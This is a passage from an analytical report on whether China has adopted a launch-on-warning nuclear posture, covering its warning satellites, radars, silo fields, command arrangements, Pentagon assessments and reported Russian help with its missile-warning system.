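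That second figure is too optimistic, because a war over Taiwan would put many conventional missiles in the air, and some might look like the start of a nuclear attack. If this made false alarms a hundred times as common, only about a third of the alarms in that week would be real. Launching on warning could then break the pledge more often than not, even though no one had decided to abandon it.

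China could reduce this risk by treating launch on warning as an option rather than a requirement, and by protecting enough of its weapons from attack that it could wait. Cheng thinks it might copy the American arrangement, with two kinds of sensor, a single decision-maker and the ability to hold fire until after the first explosion. But whenever leaders did act on a warning, keeping the no-first-use pledge would depend on the sensors and software that produced the warning. This is a bigger change than the white papers' consistent wording suggests, because under the older plan a faulty computer could hardly have made China the first to use nuclear weapons.

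### An old strategy or a new one

Zhang thinks the buildup follows an old strategy and only the main adversary has changed. He says China has always shaped its force around the country its leaders saw as the chief threat. Its 1965 missile plan matched each type of missile to particular targets, from American bases in Asia to Moscow and the continental United States. After the 1969 border clashes, the programme shifted its focus to the Soviet Union, and the resulting force had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States.

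Zhang writes that Chinese leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary after 2011, and that they set the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015–16. They worried mainly about whether enough Chinese weapons would survive an American strike and get past American missile defences. China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and now has an estimated 620.

Others see a break with minimum deterrence, the policy of keeping only as many weapons as retaliation requires. Some American officials and analysts believe that China is seeking parity with the United States, or a force with which it could coerce its neighbours or fight a limited nuclear war. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment gives more weight to domestic politics. According to Cheng, he argues that the increasingly closed circle around Xi Jinping has stifled debate about nuclear weapons and made it easier for China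 to expand its arsenal rapidly. Cheng herself sees continuity on no first use and thinks parity is probably not a goal, but she considers early warning counterstrike a real change.

The official texts can't settle whether China's nuclear policy has changed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* takes the traditional phrase "lean and effective" as a sign that it has not. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda* similarly finds that no first use and minimal deterrence have persisted in China's arms control principles for 30 years. But the arsenal more than doubled while the phrases stayed the same, so they reveal little about how large a force China would consider "lean". The promise to keep to the "minimum level required for national security" is similarly uninformative, because China decides what its security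 requires.

Zhang's explanation is also rather flexible, since almost any number of warheads could count as a response to an adversary as strong as the United States. He does make one testable claim, that the extent of the buildup will depend heavily on the missile defences and strike weapons Washington builds. If the United States limited those systems and China kept expanding its arsenal at the same rate, his explanation would be hard to defend.

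The case for a break is stronger on early warning than on strategy as a whole. On Zhang's account, China has a good reason to want to launch before impact, so it could be pursuing the old aims he describes in a new way. But survival does not fully explain why China would want both a much larger force and early warning. In the earlier example, 300 missiles, each with a 2% chance of surviving, would leave about six even without warning. Chinese planners may think that missile defences could stop six. They may also doubt that missiles in silos, which an enemy can find and target in advance, would survive even at that rate unless they were launched in time.

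## Judging whether China has adopted launch on warning

The 2013 textbook allowed China to launch before impact only "when conditions are prepared". Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, a study for a Pentagon agency, offer three tests of whether those conditions now exist. Sensors must detect, identify and track an incoming nuclear strike. Some nuclear forces must be on alert and able to launch at short notice. The command system must process the warning, let leaders decide whether and how to respond, and send out the order.

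Logan and Saunders find that China has put all three in place, though only well enough for a "rudimentary" posture, and that the PLA does not appear to have shifted to launch on warning yet. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *INSS China Nuclear Capabilities Research* dates the study to July 2025, five months before the Pentagon's latest report on the Chinese military.

The two findings are compatible because a posture describes how a force operates day to day. China could have every part of a launch-on-warning system and still keep most of its warheads in storage. It could also reserve launch on warning for a crisis, putting warheads on missiles and crews on alert only once tension rose. Whether China would launch on warning every day or only in a crisis matters for judging the role of software, because leaders would depend most on sensors and programs on an ordinary day, when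 they had no other reason to expect an attack.

### Infrared satellites

China labels its warning satellites Tongxun Jishu Shiyan (TJS), which means "communications technology test". In its annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon also calls the warning type Huoyan-1 and judges that it likely carries infrared sensors. Counting TJS launches would overstate the number of warning satellites, because the label also covers satellites with other jobs. TJS-3, for instance, has approached other countries' spacecraft several times, and the Pentagon suspects that China hid its true mission.

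CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* counts three Chinese early-warning satellites in orbit. *Nuclear weapons of China*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, gives "at least three". The Department of Defense thinks China probably launched two in 2024 and early 2025. China has five if the count of three excludes this pair and all the older satellites still work, but it may have only three if the count includes the pair.

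The Pentagon relays reports that these satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. But a geosynchronous satellite stays over roughly the same longitude and, from about 35,800 kilometres up, sees only about 42% of the Earth's surface. A satellite over China's longitudes can't see the American missile fields in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming.

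A satellite above the equator must be at about 178° west or farther east to see the ground at all three fields, but east of about 165° west it is below the horizon at Beijing. Only the narrow stretch of orbit between these longitudes, over the central Pacific, gives both a full view of the fields and a direct link to the capital. The stretch extends west to about 167° east if the satellite only has to see missiles once they are 100 kilometres up, but this reduces warning time.

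The effect of losing one satellite depends on how many watch the American missile fields. If only one does, its loss would end satellite warning of launches from them until China moved another into position, which usually takes days or weeks. Russia's Tundra satellites take turns over the same region, so losing one opens a gap of some hours a day. If two Chinese satellites share the view, losing one leaves the warning intact but removes a check against false alarms, since sunlight reflected off a cloud toward one satellite may not reach the other.

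Without a satellite watching the American missile fields, Chinese leaders, like Russian leaders with a weak satellite layer, would have to trust the radars alone or wait for the first explosion. If a key satellite failed suddenly during a crisis, they might also wonder whether the United States had disabled it.

Satellites in low orbit may eventually fill some of these gaps. China has begun to launch large low-orbit constellations, which the Department of Defense expects to help with early warning, communications and targeting. The department also reports that the PLA is fielding automated detection and tracking from low orbit. This is level 1 automation, and the department describes it as a way to watch American and allied forces, not to confirm a nuclear attack.

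### Ground radars

*Nuclear weapons of China* reports that China has four large phased-array radars. The Department of Defense refers to "several" with ranges of thousands of kilometres but does not name their sites. Analysts of satellite photographs usually place them near Huanan in the far north-east, Yiyuan in Shandong, Lin'an near Shanghai, and Korla in the western region of Xinjiang. If so, three of the four are in the east, where they are best placed to watch for missiles from the Pacific and over the Arctic. The most likely gap in coverage is to the south and south-west, toward the Indian Ocean.

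The curve of the Earth limits Chinese radars as it does Russian ones. A missile flying from Montana to the silo fields in north-western China covers about 10,000 kilometres. With a peak height of 1,200 kilometres, it would complete more than half of that route before any radar on Chinese soil could detect it. For both countries, satellites therefore add the most warning time for launches from the American interior.

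The Pentagon thinks the radars can probably corroborate an alert that first came from a satellite. That would give China the equipment for dual phenomenology, but it doesn't establish that China requires both types of sensor to confirm an attack. A commander short of time could treat the radar track as extra detail about an attack he already believed was under way.

Other Chinese sensors are less relevant to launch on warning. The Department of Defense describes over-the-horizon radars that can probably detect ships and aircraft far into the western Pacific, and two radars unveiled in November 2024 that support air defence. *Yuanwang* tracking ships can help follow intercontinental missiles, according to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2024), but a ship contributes only if it is in the right place. The Transatlantic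 Leadership Network (2026) notes that Russia has offered to help with the whole warning system since 2019.

Notices of test launches also make warning data easier to interpret, because software can match what the sensors detect with an expected launch. China and Russia have agreed to notify each other of some missile and space launches. American officials have pressed China for a similar regular arrangement, so far without success. A Chinese duty officer may therefore have less information for judging an American test than a Russian one.

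China's sensors meet the modest standard set by Logan and Saunders. China can probably detect a large missile attack from the United States and, if it comes from certain directions, check the warning with a second kind of sensor. But with only three to five satellites, the system has little backup.

### Silos, missiles and warheads

China's three new silo fields are the clearest sign that it wants forces able to launch quickly. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) lists an estimated 320 launchers for the DF-31B, the missile it assigns to the silos. Of these, 90 are in the field near Ordos, and the other 230 are presumably in the two fields farther west. The DF-31B burns solid fuel, so its crews don't have to fuel it before launch.

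China is also building about 30 silos at older sites, which brings the total to 350, according to the Arms Control Association. At one of these sites, Luanchuan in central China, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports a new field of 12 silos for the DF-5C, from an older family of liquid-fuel missiles. Silos for such missiles add much less to a launch-on-warning force.

The Department of Defense estimates that China has likely loaded DF-31-class missiles into more than 100 of the silos at the three fields, or about a third of them. It says China "very likely" intends these missiles to support early warning counterstrike.

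An American intelligence figure from 2026 gives a rough upper limit on how many silos are loaded. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, James Adams, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that China has about 400 intercontinental missiles and that the number did not increase in 2025. The Bulletin's table lists 155 launchers for intercontinental missiles other than the DF-31B. If each of those has one missile, about 245 are left for the 320 DF-31B silos, so at least 75 would be empty. Spare and test missiles would leave more silos empty. Adams's figure is therefore compatible with the Pentagon's estimate, but also with twice as many loaded silos.

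A loaded silo may also hold a missile without a warhead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists assigns 150 warheads to the DF-31B, about half the number it expects China to provide eventually. "Assigned" means that China has made a warhead for a launcher but has not necessarily fitted it. Kristensen and his colleagues think that China normally keeps most of its 620 warheads in storage. The main storage complex belongs to Base 67 of the Rocket Force, which has its headquarters in Baoji, hundreds of kilometres from any of the three silo fields.

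Researchers estimate that about 34 warheads, or 5% of China's total, might have been on missiles in January 2026. They stress that this number is very uncertain. It rests partly on American intelligence reports that some land-based missiles are at heightened readiness during exercises, and partly on what US officials suggest in private about armed submarine patrols. Each Chinese missile submarine carries 12 missiles. If one submarine at sea had one warhead on each missile, only 22 of the 34 warheads would be left for the land-based force.

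The estimate that China keeps few warheads on its missiles is the best evidence that it has not adopted launch on warning as its everyday posture, because a missile without its warhead can't take part in a nuclear launch within minutes. The evidence is indirect, since nobody outside China can see what is on top of a missile in a closed silo. If the true number were three times the estimate, about 100 warheads would be on missiles, enough to arm most of the silos that the Pentagon thinks are loaded.

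China would also have a strong motive to adopt launch on warning. In a CSIS model of an American first strike on China's silos, no more than two or three intercontinental missiles would survive, even if China filled all its new silo fields over the next decade. The model doesn't cover attacks on China's other nuclear forces, which include six missile submarines and, by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' count, 132 mobile launchers for DF-31 and DF-41 missiles. Some of these would probably survive, so China's leaders would not have to fire within minutes to avoid losing everything.

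### Launches and alert drills

In December 2024 the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre into western China. The Department of Defense revealed the launches a year later and treats them as a sign that China can rapidly launch several missiles from silos, which early warning counterstrike requires. The Arms Control Association says the department had earlier noted a similar test in September 2023, so the launches look like part of a training programme.

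The launches at the training centre are good evidence that crews can fire a group of missiles quickly, but weaker evidence of launch on warning, because the crews may have known the launch time days ahead. The Pentagon does not say how many missiles flew, how far apart the launches were, or whether a satellite or radar alert started the sequence. An exercise that ran from a simulated satellite alert through a leadership decision to a launch would be much closer to launch on warning.

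In September 2024 the Rocket Force fired an unarmed DF-31B from Hainan island about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, China's first such launch into the ocean since 1980. The Department of Defense thinks the test probably allowed China to check the missile's performance over its full range, which it can't do in tests inside its own borders. China told the United States and several other governments beforehand. The test makes the missile more credible but doesn't show how fast a crew could fire it.

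The Rocket Force's newspaper has also reported alert drills. PLA textbooks recommend "high alert duty" and compare it with the readiness of some American and Russian nuclear forces. In the early 2020s the Pentagon described drills in which a missile battalion stands ready to launch and units take turns in standby positions, sometimes monthly. A service newspaper has reasons to make units look ready, so its reports are better evidence of what the Rocket Force practises than of how well it performs. The rotation also implies that off-duty units are less ready.

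Some of the equipment may not work. The Department of Defense says corruption in procurement led to problems that included malfunctioning lids on missile silos. A stuck lid would prevent a launch within minutes, though crews might have time to repair it if China planned to fire hours or days later. The department does not say how many lids were faulty or whether China has fixed them.

### Who decides, and how fast

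The command test is the hardest to check from outside. *Nuclear weapons of China* says that, under the official rule, the Politburo, a Communist Party leadership body of about two dozen people, and the Central Military Commission must jointly authorise both putting nuclear weapons on alert and using them. That text is a copied encyclopaedia article, which is a weak source for such an important rule. The 2025 white paper mentions only the commission's orders to the units, but the Politburo could still have a role before those orders are given.

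Two dozen people can't assemble, hear a warning and agree on a response within minutes. If the rule is real, China could follow it and still launch on warning only if both bodies approved a response in advance, perhaps when they put the force on alert. Otherwise Xi Jinping, who heads both the party and the commission, would have to decide alone or with a few others. That would resemble the American arrangement that Cheng thinks China might copy.

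During a crisis, China's leaders might approve a launch in advance, to be carried out if satellites and radars both reported a large attack. The system would be at level 3 on the four-level automation scale if Rocket Force officers had to confirm the reports and send the order, and at level 4 if a computer did both. Nothing in the evidence from Logan and Saunders or the Pentagon suggests that China has built a level 4 system.

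Some evidence suggests that the Rocket Force has made its command system faster by removing safeguards. Richter and Tom found that in November 2025 China's National Defense University praised a director at the Rocket Force Equipment Research Academy for eliminating security measures that slowed command and control. The university did not specify which measures he eliminated. Removing rules that mainly governed the handling of secret documents may have done little harm, but removing checks that an order was genuine would have made an unauthorised or mistaken order easier to carry out. Either way, the university's praise for removing safeguards to gain speed reflects a different priority from that of the American designers who meant their weapon locks to slow things down.

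The Department of Defense wrote in its 2024 report on China that the PLA hopes to use AI in future command systems to process reconnaissance data, recognise targets automatically and support commanders' decisions. It said the PLA was already using data analysis to combine many kinds of information into a real-time picture, and was giving units at several levels a common command platform. The passage concerns joint operations and doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The 2025 edition describes similar uses of AI in the PLA's main concept for fighting the United States, again without connecting them to nuclear command. These passages show that level 2 automation is spreading through the PLA, but not that it is used in deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons.

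Recent purges complicate any arrangement that depends on fast, trusted reports. The Department of Defense lists three members of the Central Military Commission whom Xi removed, suspended or reportedly detained between October 2023 and March 2025, including He Weidong, one of its two vice chairmen. China also fired two commanders of the Rocket Force and brought in senior officers from the navy and air force. A year before he was purged, He Weidong had complained about poor equipment and false reports to the commission's leaders.

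A leader who knew that officers had lied to him about equipment might hesitate to let them keep armed missiles ready to fire, and so might leave the warheads in storage under central control. He might also prefer a warning that came straight from a sensor, so that officers could not alter it. Both are guesses about Xi's thinking, and the Pentagon finds it hard to say how much the purges have affected the PLA's progress.

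Logan and Saunders are probably right that the command structure could manage a launch before impact if Xi were available and the force were already on alert. Its ability to do so at night, with no crisis under way, is much less certain.

### How the Pentagon's wording changed

Much of what people write about Chinese launch on warning comes from the Pentagon's annual reports, so their exact wording matters. This section takes the 2019 wording from a quotation in The National Interest's *The Pentagon Reports* and the 2020 wording from The Washington Times (2020).

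| Edition | Wording | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | China "is working to develop a space-based early warning capability" | Satellites still in development |
| 2020 | China is raising readiness "by moving to a launch-on-warning (LOW) posture" | An expanded silo force |
| December 2025 | China "probably made progress on its attempts to achieve" early warning counterstrike | Two more satellites, large radars, rapid launches, over 100 loaded silos |

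The evidence became much stronger between 2019 and 2025. In 2019 the Pentagon discussed a warning capability that might one day make launch on warning possible. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Pentagon's 2019 China Report* (2019) gives the Pentagon's count of 90 intercontinental missiles, fewer than the number of new silos that the Pentagon now thinks are loaded. The Pentagon's 2020 report relied partly on a new silo, smaller than those for China's old liquid-fuel missiles, at a western training range. By 2025 the Pentagon could cite hundreds of silos and tests of the kind of launch they would need.

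The evidence has strengthened more than the Pentagon's conclusion. In 2020 the Pentagon wrote that China was moving to a new posture, which implies a decision about how the force operates. In 2025 it made a weaker claim, that China was probably making progress on attempts to achieve a capability. It also expects China to keep refining and practising the capability through the rest of the decade. If "probably" has its usual meaning in American intelligence, the Pentagon puts the chance of even this progress at between 55% and 80%.

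The missing 2020 phrase is weak evidence that the Pentagon changed its assessment, because the change in wording may be partly editorial. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that the new edition focuses on recent developments and omits much of the general background that earlier editions repeated. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also reported that the new edition's language differs from that of recent editions.

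The Department of Defense calls China's early warning counterstrike "similar to" launch on warning, while Erickson (2025) calls it "essentially" launch on warning. Erickson's wording is fair as shorthand, but it is stronger, and a reader who saw only that description might conclude that China already operates like the United States or Russia.

The Department of Defense seems not to have published a 2026 edition of its China report by early October 2026. Its *2024 China Military Power Report* (2024) came out on 18 December, and the next edition on 23 December 2025. For now, Adams's testimony is the more recent official American view. According to UNIAN, he told Congress that the readiness of China's nuclear forces is rising, but UNIAN's account does not mention a launch-on-warning posture.

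### Does the Pentagon underestimate the force?

Some critics think the Pentagon's estimates of China's nuclear forces are too low. The most recent is Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official now at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation. He makes this criticism of the Pentagon's annual reports in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, though he considers them very good on many issues.

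The Pentagon's record partly supports him. In 2020 it estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads and would double that number within ten years. By 2024 its estimate was in the low 600s, so either China had tripled its stockpile in four years or the 2020 figure was too low. The Federation of American Scientists had already put the number at about 290 in 2019, and its estimate now looks more accurate.

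But the Pentagon has erred in both directions. In the same 2019 review, the Federation judged that the Pentagon's count of 90 intercontinental missile launchers was at the high end of what was plausible. It noted that the Pentagon's missile estimates had fluctuated considerably, and found that the 2019 figures for medium-range missiles were inconsistent about how many were nuclear.

China's stockpile would have to grow faster to reach the forecast of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. By the Federation's estimates, it has grown by an average of about 47 warheads a year since 2019, and it would have to grow by about 84 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030. The Arms Control Association cites image analysis showing that China has expanded a warhead plant at Pingtong in Sichuan, which could make the faster growth possible. But the Department of Defense reports that warhead production slowed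 in 2024 and that two reactors China needs for new weapons-grade plutonium are behind schedule.

Even if Schneider is right about the size of the arsenal, that wouldn't show that China has adopted launch on warning. Several hundred extra warheads in storage would give China more to retaliate with after an attack, which would reduce the need to fire early. Keeping a much smaller number of warheads on the DF-31B missiles in the silo fields all year would be far stronger evidence of launch on warning.

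## Checking the reports of Russian help for China's warning system

Many accounts credit part of China's warning system to Russia. Nearly all of them go back to a few sentences Putin spoke at the Valdai Club meeting in Sochi on 3 October 2019. MEMRI, an American institute that translates foreign media, published excerpts from the Kremlin's transcript. *Russia Aiding China On Missile Early Warning System* (Dahlgren, 2019) quotes him in English as saying Russia was helping China "to create a missile-warning system, a missile-attack warning system". The second phrase is the formal name of Russia's own system, so he was probably clarifying the first.

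According to TASS's *Russia helping China to create early missile warning system, says Putin*, Putin did not think he was revealing a big secret when he disclosed the help. He said the system would drastically improve China's defences and that only the United States and Russia had such systems, but he did not say what Russia was supplying. He also had a reason to make the help sound important. Felgenhauer's (2019) *Russia Exports Its Missile Early-Warning Knowhow to China*, a Jamestown Foundation article, reports that he was listing joint technology projects and describing the relationship as an alliance.

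Some specialists already knew about the plan. Stefanovich writes that a Russian general, Evgeny Buzhinsky, mentioned it at a conference in May 2019, and that China had reportedly asked several times to study Russia's experience.

The day after Putin spoke, his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, declined to say when the system would be operational, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Hails Special Relationship With China Amid Missile System Cooperation*. China confirmed the project two weeks later. Its ambassador in Moscow, Zhang Hanhui, called the system defensive and said cooperation was in its initial phase, according to TASS's *China hopes for success of work with Russia to create warning system* (2019). Both governments have therefore publicly acknowledged Russia's help, which is rare in this field. It is harder to establish what the help consisted of and whether any of it is in use.

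### Warning and missile defence

Some outlets mistakenly described the warning system as a missile defence system. Adamczyk (2019) wrote in *Putin*, a UPI story, that Russia was helping China build a missile defence system able to counter ballistic and cruise missiles, but then quoted Putin talking about a warning system. Kyiv Post carried a Guardian article with the same mistake in its headline, although the text correctly described a system to warn of launches.

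A missile defence system tries to shoot missiles down, so it needs interceptors and radars that track a warhead accurately enough to guide an interceptor to it. A warning system only has to establish that an attack is under way, roughly how large it is and where it is heading. The two can share data, and Russia's warning system also supports Moscow's missile defences.

The mistake matters because interceptors would limit the damage from an attack, while a warning system gives leaders the chance to retaliate before the missiles land. Interception also happens so fast that software has to run most of it, so someone who read only the headline might conclude that Russia had sold China a highly automated weapon.

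### The Vympel contract

The best evidence of what the help involves comes from Sergei Boyev, the chief designer of Russia's own warning system and head of Vympel, a Russian company that works on missile warning and missile defence. On 4 October 2019 he told TASS that his specialists were modelling China's future national warning system, but he refused to elaborate.

The price most often given for this work is $60 million. Felgenhauer reports at least one contract of that size to develop software for the Chinese system, in a passage that cites the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* of 6 October 2019. The Diplomat's *Russia-China Strategic Alliance Gets a New Boost with Missile Early Warning System* (2019) also credits *Vedomosti* and gives "around $60 million" for software. It adds that Vympel and Kometa, the prime contractor for Russia's warning satellites, would do much of the work.

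These articles count as one source for the $60 million figure. They even share an unusual misspelling of the Russian name for a warning system ("Systema Preduprezdenya"), so one may have drawn on the other. Boyev has spoken publicly of signed contracts but gave TASS no price. The figure is plausible, but it comes from newspaper reporting, and neither Vympel nor either government seems to have confirmed it.

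Sixty million dollars, if the figure is right, could pay for software and several years of study, but not for the satellites and large radars of a national warning system. Felgenhauer mentions that Russia's Defence Ministry was then suing the space company RKK Energia for $78 million over failures in the Tundra satellite programme, and that later reports put the claim at about $550 million.

The software's function matters more than its price. "Modelling" most naturally means simulation. Engineers would enter possible radar sites and satellite orbits, run imaginary attacks, and see how early each arrangement detected them. This kind of design tool would not need to be running when a real missile was in flight. Operational software would take live data from the sensors and produce the warning itself. The press reports of "software for the early-warning system" could mean either, but Boyev's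 own description fits the design tool better.

### What happened after 2019

On 24 August 2020, in TASS's *Russia achieves certain success in helping China* (2020), Boyev said Vympel was working on elements of the system under signed contracts, "in particular, in the area of space control". He claimed certain successes but said it was too early to speak of a full system, and that details would become clear once "preliminary studies" were complete. He said the pandemic had slowed the work and he could not give a completion date.

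Space control means tracking objects in orbit, which helps a warning system rule out known satellites and debris. Boyev's remark suggests that Vympel had moved beyond pure simulation in at least this area, though he didn't say whether it had delivered anything.

His August 2020 interview appears to be the last public statement from Russian industry on how the work was going. Neither government seems to have announced since then that Russia had finished a stage, delivered equipment or ended the project. This silence is weak evidence either way, because the war in Ukraine has given both countries more reason to keep military cooperation quiet.

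Several later reports of apparent progress add little. DefenseMirror's *Chinese Missile Early Warning System-with Russian Help-May be Nearing Completion* (2020) appeared two months before Boyev said it was too early to talk about a full system. It described the Chinese system as based on Russia's Tundra satellites and Voronezh radars, which Boyev did not say. StrategyPage's *Strategic Weapons* (2021) claimed that the two countries had agreed in early 2021 to develop a joint system, and that China had used its old claims to Russian territory as leverage. It gives no visible source.

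The dates in these reports can also mislead. TASS's own 2020 article places Putin's announcement in December 2019. The Moscow Times interview *How Cozy Is Russia and China's Military Relationship?* (2019) appears at a web address dated September 2026, so a search may present it as new.

In July 2026 *Der Spiegel*, *The Insider* and *Le Monde* published an investigation based on what they described as leaked documents. *Bericht* (2026), a report on the German financial site FinanzNachrichten, says Russia and China secretly agreed to develop a next-generation air and missile defence system together. According to Mondo's *Procurjeli tajni dokumenti*, the documents record a 2023 meeting in Moscow where the two sides agreed on deeper technical cooperation, and a forum in Yekaterinburg in December 2024 with about 80 senior participants. The planned system would intercept ballistic and hypersonic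 missiles. The Chinese embassy in Berlin said the claims had no factual basis.

If the documents are genuine, Russia and China were still willing to work together on sensitive missile technology five years after Putin's announcement. That makes continued work on warning somewhat more likely. But the documents concern a plan for interceptors, and they don't show that work on warning progressed or that Vympel completed its earlier project.

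### How specialists read the announcement

Stefanovich, writing soon after Putin spoke, thought the help was "likely limited to consultancy services" and that the two sides were still studying what form cooperation could take. Trenin (2019), then director of the Carnegie Moscow Center, inferred broader help in *How Cozy Is Russia and China’s Military Relationship?*. He did not think China was buying a complete system outright, but concluded that Russia would help it build or upgrade radars, satellites and data analysis centres. Felgenhauer emphasised money and influence. He thought if China also bought Russia's S-500 interceptors, Russia could help shape a combined Chinese network for warning and missile defence.

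Ten months later, in August 2020, Boyev said that preliminary studies were still under way, which supports Stefanovich more than the other two. Trenin may prove right about what the project became, but he inferred its scope when few details were public.

The Chinese response adds little detail. According to DefenseMirror, a June 2020 commentary in the *Global Times*, a semi-official Chinese newspaper, said Russia was helping China build a system that could significantly increase China's defence capabilities. The commentary appeared around the time Chinese troops marched in Moscow's Victory Day parade, and it referred to Putin's 2019 remark. It suggests that Beijing was happy for the story to circulate, but it isn't independent confirmation.

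Trenin also thought that a finished warning system would let China adopt launch on warning, and would make it more confident and therefore steadier. Experts in TASS's *China’s new missile warning system to reduce probability of big war* likewise expected the system to make conflict between nuclear powers less likely. Stefanovich, more cautiously, thought that giving China's leaders accurate information would help stability, but that the system would harm it if China reorganised its nuclear forces around preventive strikes or treated the system as part of a missile shield.

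### What China could not build itself

In 2019, Dahlgren wrote that China had several long-range radars but had not yet deployed a larger warning system for its homeland. The question is therefore which of the missing parts Russia was well equipped to supply.

| Possible help | Evidence that Russia gave it | China's own position |
|---|---|---|
| Radars or radar parts | Stefanovich thought parts the most likely delivery; no confirmed sale | Already had large radars in 2019 |
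| Satellite parts | The Diplomat reported that Kometa was involved; Trenin expected help with satellites | Now has at least three warning satellites |
| Processing software | A reported $60 million contract of unclear purpose | Little is public |
| Design advice and space tracking | TASS quotes Boyev on both the studies and "space control" | Less experience of running a complete system |
| Training | Joint computer exercises on missile defence | Crews had little experience of satellite warning in 2019 |
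| Live warning data | None | Gaps in coverage that Russian sensors might help fill |

Stefanovich expected any deliveries to involve radars because Russia had nearly finished its own radar network, while its satellite network was incomplete. But China needed radars least. A complete Voronezh station would be large enough for analysts to find in satellite photographs, as they found China's own radars, but there seems to be no reliable report of one in China. Individual components would be much harder to detect.

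Satellites were a bigger gap for China in 2019, but Russia had less to offer there because its own satellites were behind schedule and probably carried dated sensors. China may have wanted advice on recognising a missile plume from orbit, but it had less reason to want the Russian sensor.

Russia's most useful contribution may have been its experience. It had operated a warning system for almost 50 years and had a record of false alarms that China could not have accumulated. A list of the natural effects that had caused them, such as sunlight, would help engineers test a new system. Some cases would not apply to China's satellites above the equator, because sunlight reaches them at different angles than it reaches Russian satellites on elongated orbits.

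Stefanovich also believes the Soviet Union upgraded its warning system in the 1980s to deal with American intermediate-range missiles in Europe, which would have arrived much sooner than missiles from the United States. He thinks China might face a similar problem if the United States based such missiles in Asia. According to the policy website China-US Focus, it was unclear whether the Russian project would cover shorter-range missiles or cruise missiles, which give off less heat.

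Help of this kind leaves few traces. A satellite photograph of a finished station cannot show an engineer's advice on where to put the radar or which reflections to ignore. China's later progress is also poor evidence of Russian help, since China could have made it alone.

### Shared warning data

Another claim is that Russia already warns China of missile launches by third countries, or soon will. The argument for sharing such warnings is geographical. The Diplomat quotes Song Zhongping, a military analyst in Hong Kong, who says that American missiles aimed at China would probably fly over the Arctic, where Russia's system could detect them, allowing Moscow to alert Beijing.

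A rough calculation suggests that Russian radars would add only a few minutes of warning. If a missile flew from Montana to the silo field near Hami in north-western China, with a peak height of 1,200 kilometres, the curve of the Earth would hide it from Russia's radar at Vorkuta for about the first 4,000 kilometres and from China's radar near Huanan for about the first 5,000. The missile would cover the roughly 1,000 kilometres between those two points in three or four minutes. This assumes that both radars are powerful enough to detect the missile and face the right way. Russian satellites could add more time by detecting the launch itself, but it is unclear how many of them still work. China's newer satellites might by now be as useful to Russia as Russia's are to China.

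Live sharing would require a secure link between the two warning centres and a common format for positions, times and confidence in a detection. The governments would also have to decide whether to send raw measurements or only simple alerts, such as "launch detected, probably from Montana". Alerts would be hard for the other side to check, but raw measurements would expose how sensitive each sensor was and where it was blind. Each side would also need a rule for what to do if its partner reported an attack that its own sensors had not detected.

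The political difficulty is greater than the technical one. The Diplomat doubts that the two countries would operate such systems jointly, because they have fought in the past and states guard their warning equipment closely. Chinese radars that look north for American missiles might also detect Russian ones. Trenin thought an improved Chinese system would give China only a small advantage over Russia if their friendship soured, which helps explain why Russia was willing to help. But sharing live Russian warning data with China would be a much larger concession than selling it advice.

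In 2019 Stefanovich considered it "quite possible" that Russia and China would work on protocols for exchanging warning data. Felgenhauer reported no immediate plans for a joint system. Since then, the claim that the countries agreed to one has appeared only in weak reports such as StrategyPage's. No known public document or official statement shows that a live link exists.

Two existing forms of cooperation might look like such a link. Stefanovich mentions joint Russian–Chinese missile defence exercises on computers, with a third round due soon after he wrote. In such exercises, officers can practise responding to a simulated attack on a shared display. They would learn each other's terms and procedures, and their engineers might have to agree on a message format. Because the attack is simulated, neither country has to reveal what its real sensors can detect. The exercises make data sharing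 somewhat easier to set up, but they are not evidence that the two countries share warning data.

Russia and China also notify each other of certain ballistic missile launches under an agreement that Stefanovich dates to 2010. Each government reports its own launches, which requires only a message channel between them, not shared radar measurements. As Stefanovich describes it, the agreement doesn't commit Russia to telling China about an American launch.

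### If Russian software were in use

China's acquisition of Russian command software has one precedent. The Insider's *Documents confirm Russia is helping China develop a system* reports that Beijing bought documentation for an automated Russian command system for landing operations. That system is unrelated to nuclear warning, but the purchase makes the reported warning contract more believable. It also suggests that China may want to learn from Russian software and adapt it.

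The effect of Russian software on China's nuclear automation would depend on what the software does. A simulation used to plan the network would have no direct role in a real alert, although its assumptions about what an attack looks like could influence where China placed its sensors. Space-tracking software would be level 1 automation. It might classify an object as known debris and remove it from the list of possible missiles before an officer saw it.

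Software that combined detections and assigned a threat level would be level 2, where the Russian model would matter most. If China also copied the Russian procedure that Ryabikhin describes, a false warning could reach its leaders without a duty officer's approval. But China could use the same software and still require an officer to release each report. Finding Russian code in a Chinese command post would not show how much authority Chinese officers had, nor would it be evidence that a computer could order a launch.

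Russian help would not be evidence that China's warning system uses AI. Russia's own system seems to run on hand-written rules, and none of the reports about the Vympel contract mentions machine learning. The Chinese system could still contain learned models, but China could have developed those itself.

Common software would also make shared warnings less trustworthy. Suppose the Russian and Chinese systems each raised ten false alarms a year while watching the same events, and one in ten came from a flaw in rules they both used. Both would then report the same nonexistent attack about once a year. Leaders in Beijing might treat a matching warning from Moscow as independent confirmation, even though the same flawed rule had produced both. To avoid this, China would need to know which software the two systems shared and keep at least one way of checking for an attack that did not depend on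 it.

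## Working out how much time a warning leaves for a decision

A warning lets leaders launch before impact only if they still have time to act on it. That time is

*D* = *F* − *A* − *L*

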